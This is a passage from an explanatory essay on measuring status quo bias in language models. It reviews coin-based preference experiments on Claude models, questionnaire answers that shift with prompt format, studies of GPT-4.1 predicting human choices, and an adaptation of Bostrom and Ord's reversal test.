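| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 20% |

The last figure for Sonnet 3.7 is calculated from the average number of letters it read in each room. When there were no coins, the two Claude 4 models' reading matched their stated interests, but Sonnet 3.7's stated interests hardly affected its reading. Opus 4 still read most in its favourite room under both coin systems. Sonnet 4 narrowly did so when that room was expensive, but moved to the room with criticism when that paid best.

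Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold price difference should have driven visits to the favourite room towards zero, so the remaining visits suggest a strong preference. This would follow if the models valued the coins, but the researchers never told them what coins were for, and paying 20 coins is no sacrifice if they are worthless. The models also paid or earned coins on entering a room, whether or not they read anything there, and some went in and out repeatedly to collect them. Each condition had only ten sessions per model. The shift in behaviour shows that coins mattered somewhat, but the results don't show how many coins the preferred topics were worth to the models, as a switching point would.

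A second experiment shows that a model's statements may prove little by themselves. The researchers gave four models a 42-item questionnaire on well-being, one item per call. Total scores could range from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 in the ordinary version and 204 when it had to put its answers in a block of code. Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 210 to 253 after it read an unrelated conversation between two people on a park bench. Within each version, the answers to different items were still fairly consistent with each other.

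A model can give a coherent account of itself that changes with irrelevant details of the prompt, so consistency within one prompt is weak evidence against the view that wording explains its choices. A tester who asks a model whether it values continuity should ask in several formats, then check whether the answers predict its switching points. A model that says it has no attachment to the current supplier but turns down an extra $12 a month to keep it would fail that check. Answers that matched the switching points would be better evidence, but not conclusive, because the same training could have taught the model both to describe itself as cautious and to act that way.

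### Predicting what a person would choose

Two papers from 2026 bear on the prediction reading. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) used a chatbot to ask 1,100 people the 1988 questions about the safety budget, an inheritance and college jobs. Some people first answered simple questions, such as what music they liked, while others did sums and memorised details. The harder conversation did not significantly change the status quo bias.

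They then gave several models each participant's age, sex, nationality and similar details, along with the conversation up to the decision, and told them to answer the question as that participant. GPT-4.1 showed a significant bias in the budget and college questions but not in the investment question, the same pattern the paper reports for people.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, report on 1,648 people. This is not an independent confirmation, because the total consists of the same 1,100 people and another 548 who answered questions about framing. The second paper does add open models and a breakdown of how much the personal information helped. These are the shares of individual choices that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly:

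| Question | Question only | With personal details | With details and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Investment | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| College jobs | 61% | 56% | 53% |

The added information helped only with the investment question. Replacing people's replies in the conversation with random text also made little difference. So GPT-4.1 seems to have relied on a general idea of how people answer such questions, and perhaps on the kind of conversation that came before, but hardly at all on what each person had said.

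Success at this task is evidence that a model can reproduce human bias, but a model can do that without sharing the bias, just as a pollster can correctly forecast that voters will keep their mayor without supporting the mayor. The result would look the same whether the model had a strong attachment to existing options or none, so it isn't evidence of an attachment. The same caution applies to the safety budget study by Horton and colleagues, whose simulated respondents were assigned beliefs.

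The instructions also changed how much bias GPT-4.1 showed. Pilli and Nallur measured the bias with Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two percentages that cannot exceed about 3.1. For the budget question after the simple conversation, h was 1.50 when the prompt only called the model a participant and 0.99 when it asked for natural, everyday answers. When the prompt told the model to be highly susceptible to biases, h rose to 2.78, and a strong bias also appeared in the investment question. One would expect these results from a model that adapts its answers to the person it is playing.

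However, the papers do not rule out that the model has a bias of its own. When Pilli and Nallur removed the personal details, the conversation and the instruction to act as a participant, GPT-4.1 still gave biased answers. They take this as a sign that the bias is a stable feature of the model. The model could also be recalling famous questions, or predicting a person's answer by default, since a prompt that begins "You are currently an assistant professor" already assigns it a role. In the budget and college questions, the current option also always came first, so position bias may have contributed.

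The published effect sizes are also hard to interpret. After the simple conversation, 70% of people chose College A when it was their current employer and 53% chose it when College B was, a label effect of 17 points. That gives an h of about 0.35, but the paper reports 0.46, which matches the gap between how often people kept College A (70%) and how often they kept College B (47%). That gap depends partly on which college people liked better. GPT-4.1's value for the same question was 2.78, about as high as groups of this size allow. If Pilli and Nallur compared how often GPT-4.1 chose College A under each label, it always kept its current job. If they compared how often it kept each college, as they seem to have done for people, it always picked the same college and the label had no effect. We would need the raw choices to tell which happened.

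A better test of whether a model is only predicting human choices would use invented people whose habits differ from those in the training data. For example, the prompts could describe a town where residents draw lots for their storage firm and usually change it within a month because they enjoy variety. One prompt would ask which firm a typical resident will choose, and another would ask which firm gives the resident better value. A model that only predicts should favour the new firm in the first prompt and ignore which firm is current in the second. If it favours the current firm in both, knowledge of human bias is a poor explanation.

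### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a check for choices that lie along a scale, such as a speed limit or the size of a budget. Someone who thinks that raising a quantity would make things worse should also consider lowering it. If they think that would also make things worse, they should explain why the present level is the best available, or at least better than the levels near it. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

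Suppose a library opens for 40 hours a week, and a model advises against both 45 hours and 35. The two answers are consistent, since 40 hours could be the best schedule, but it would be a coincidence if the library already had the best one, and the model should be able to explain why it does. If the plausible schedules run from 20 to 80 hours in steps of five, one picked at random would have a 1 in 13 chance of being the best. This test of asking about a change in each direction can't be applied to a choice between two suppliers, because switching suppliers has no opposite direction.

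There may be a good reason to keep the current schedule. The librarians may have tried others and found that 40 hours worked best. Readers may have arranged their lives around the present hours, or any change may bring disruption or risk that outweighs a small gain. Failing the test therefore shifts the burden of proof but doesn't prove bias. A model can also fail for an unrelated reason, such as a tendency to answer "no" to both proposals, so the tester should also ask it to pick from a list of schedules.

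A model can also pass the test and still have a status quo bias. Suppose a model would recommend 45 hours if the prompt didn't give the current schedule, but moves its recommendation a quarter of the way towards the current schedule when it does. It recommends 40 hours when the current schedule is 25, and 50 when it is 65. The model passes because it supports a change in both cases, but the difference in the current schedule has shifted its recommendation by 10 hours. This bias can be detected by changing which number of hours is labelled as current and comparing the recommendations.

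Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which makes some of the explanations other than status quo bias harder to defend. Their example concerns human intelligence, but the test can also be applied to the library. A staffing rule is about to cut the schedule from 40 hours to 35, and the model advises the town to fund five extra hours to prevent this. A year later the rule lapses, and the library will open for 45 hours unless the town withdraws the money. If the model now advises keeping the money, it accepts the 45 hours it originally rejected. To justify this, it would need to point to something that has changed in the meantime, such as the cost of dismissing the staff who work the extra hours. The tester can remove that reason by stating in the prompt that their contracts end on the day the rule lapses.
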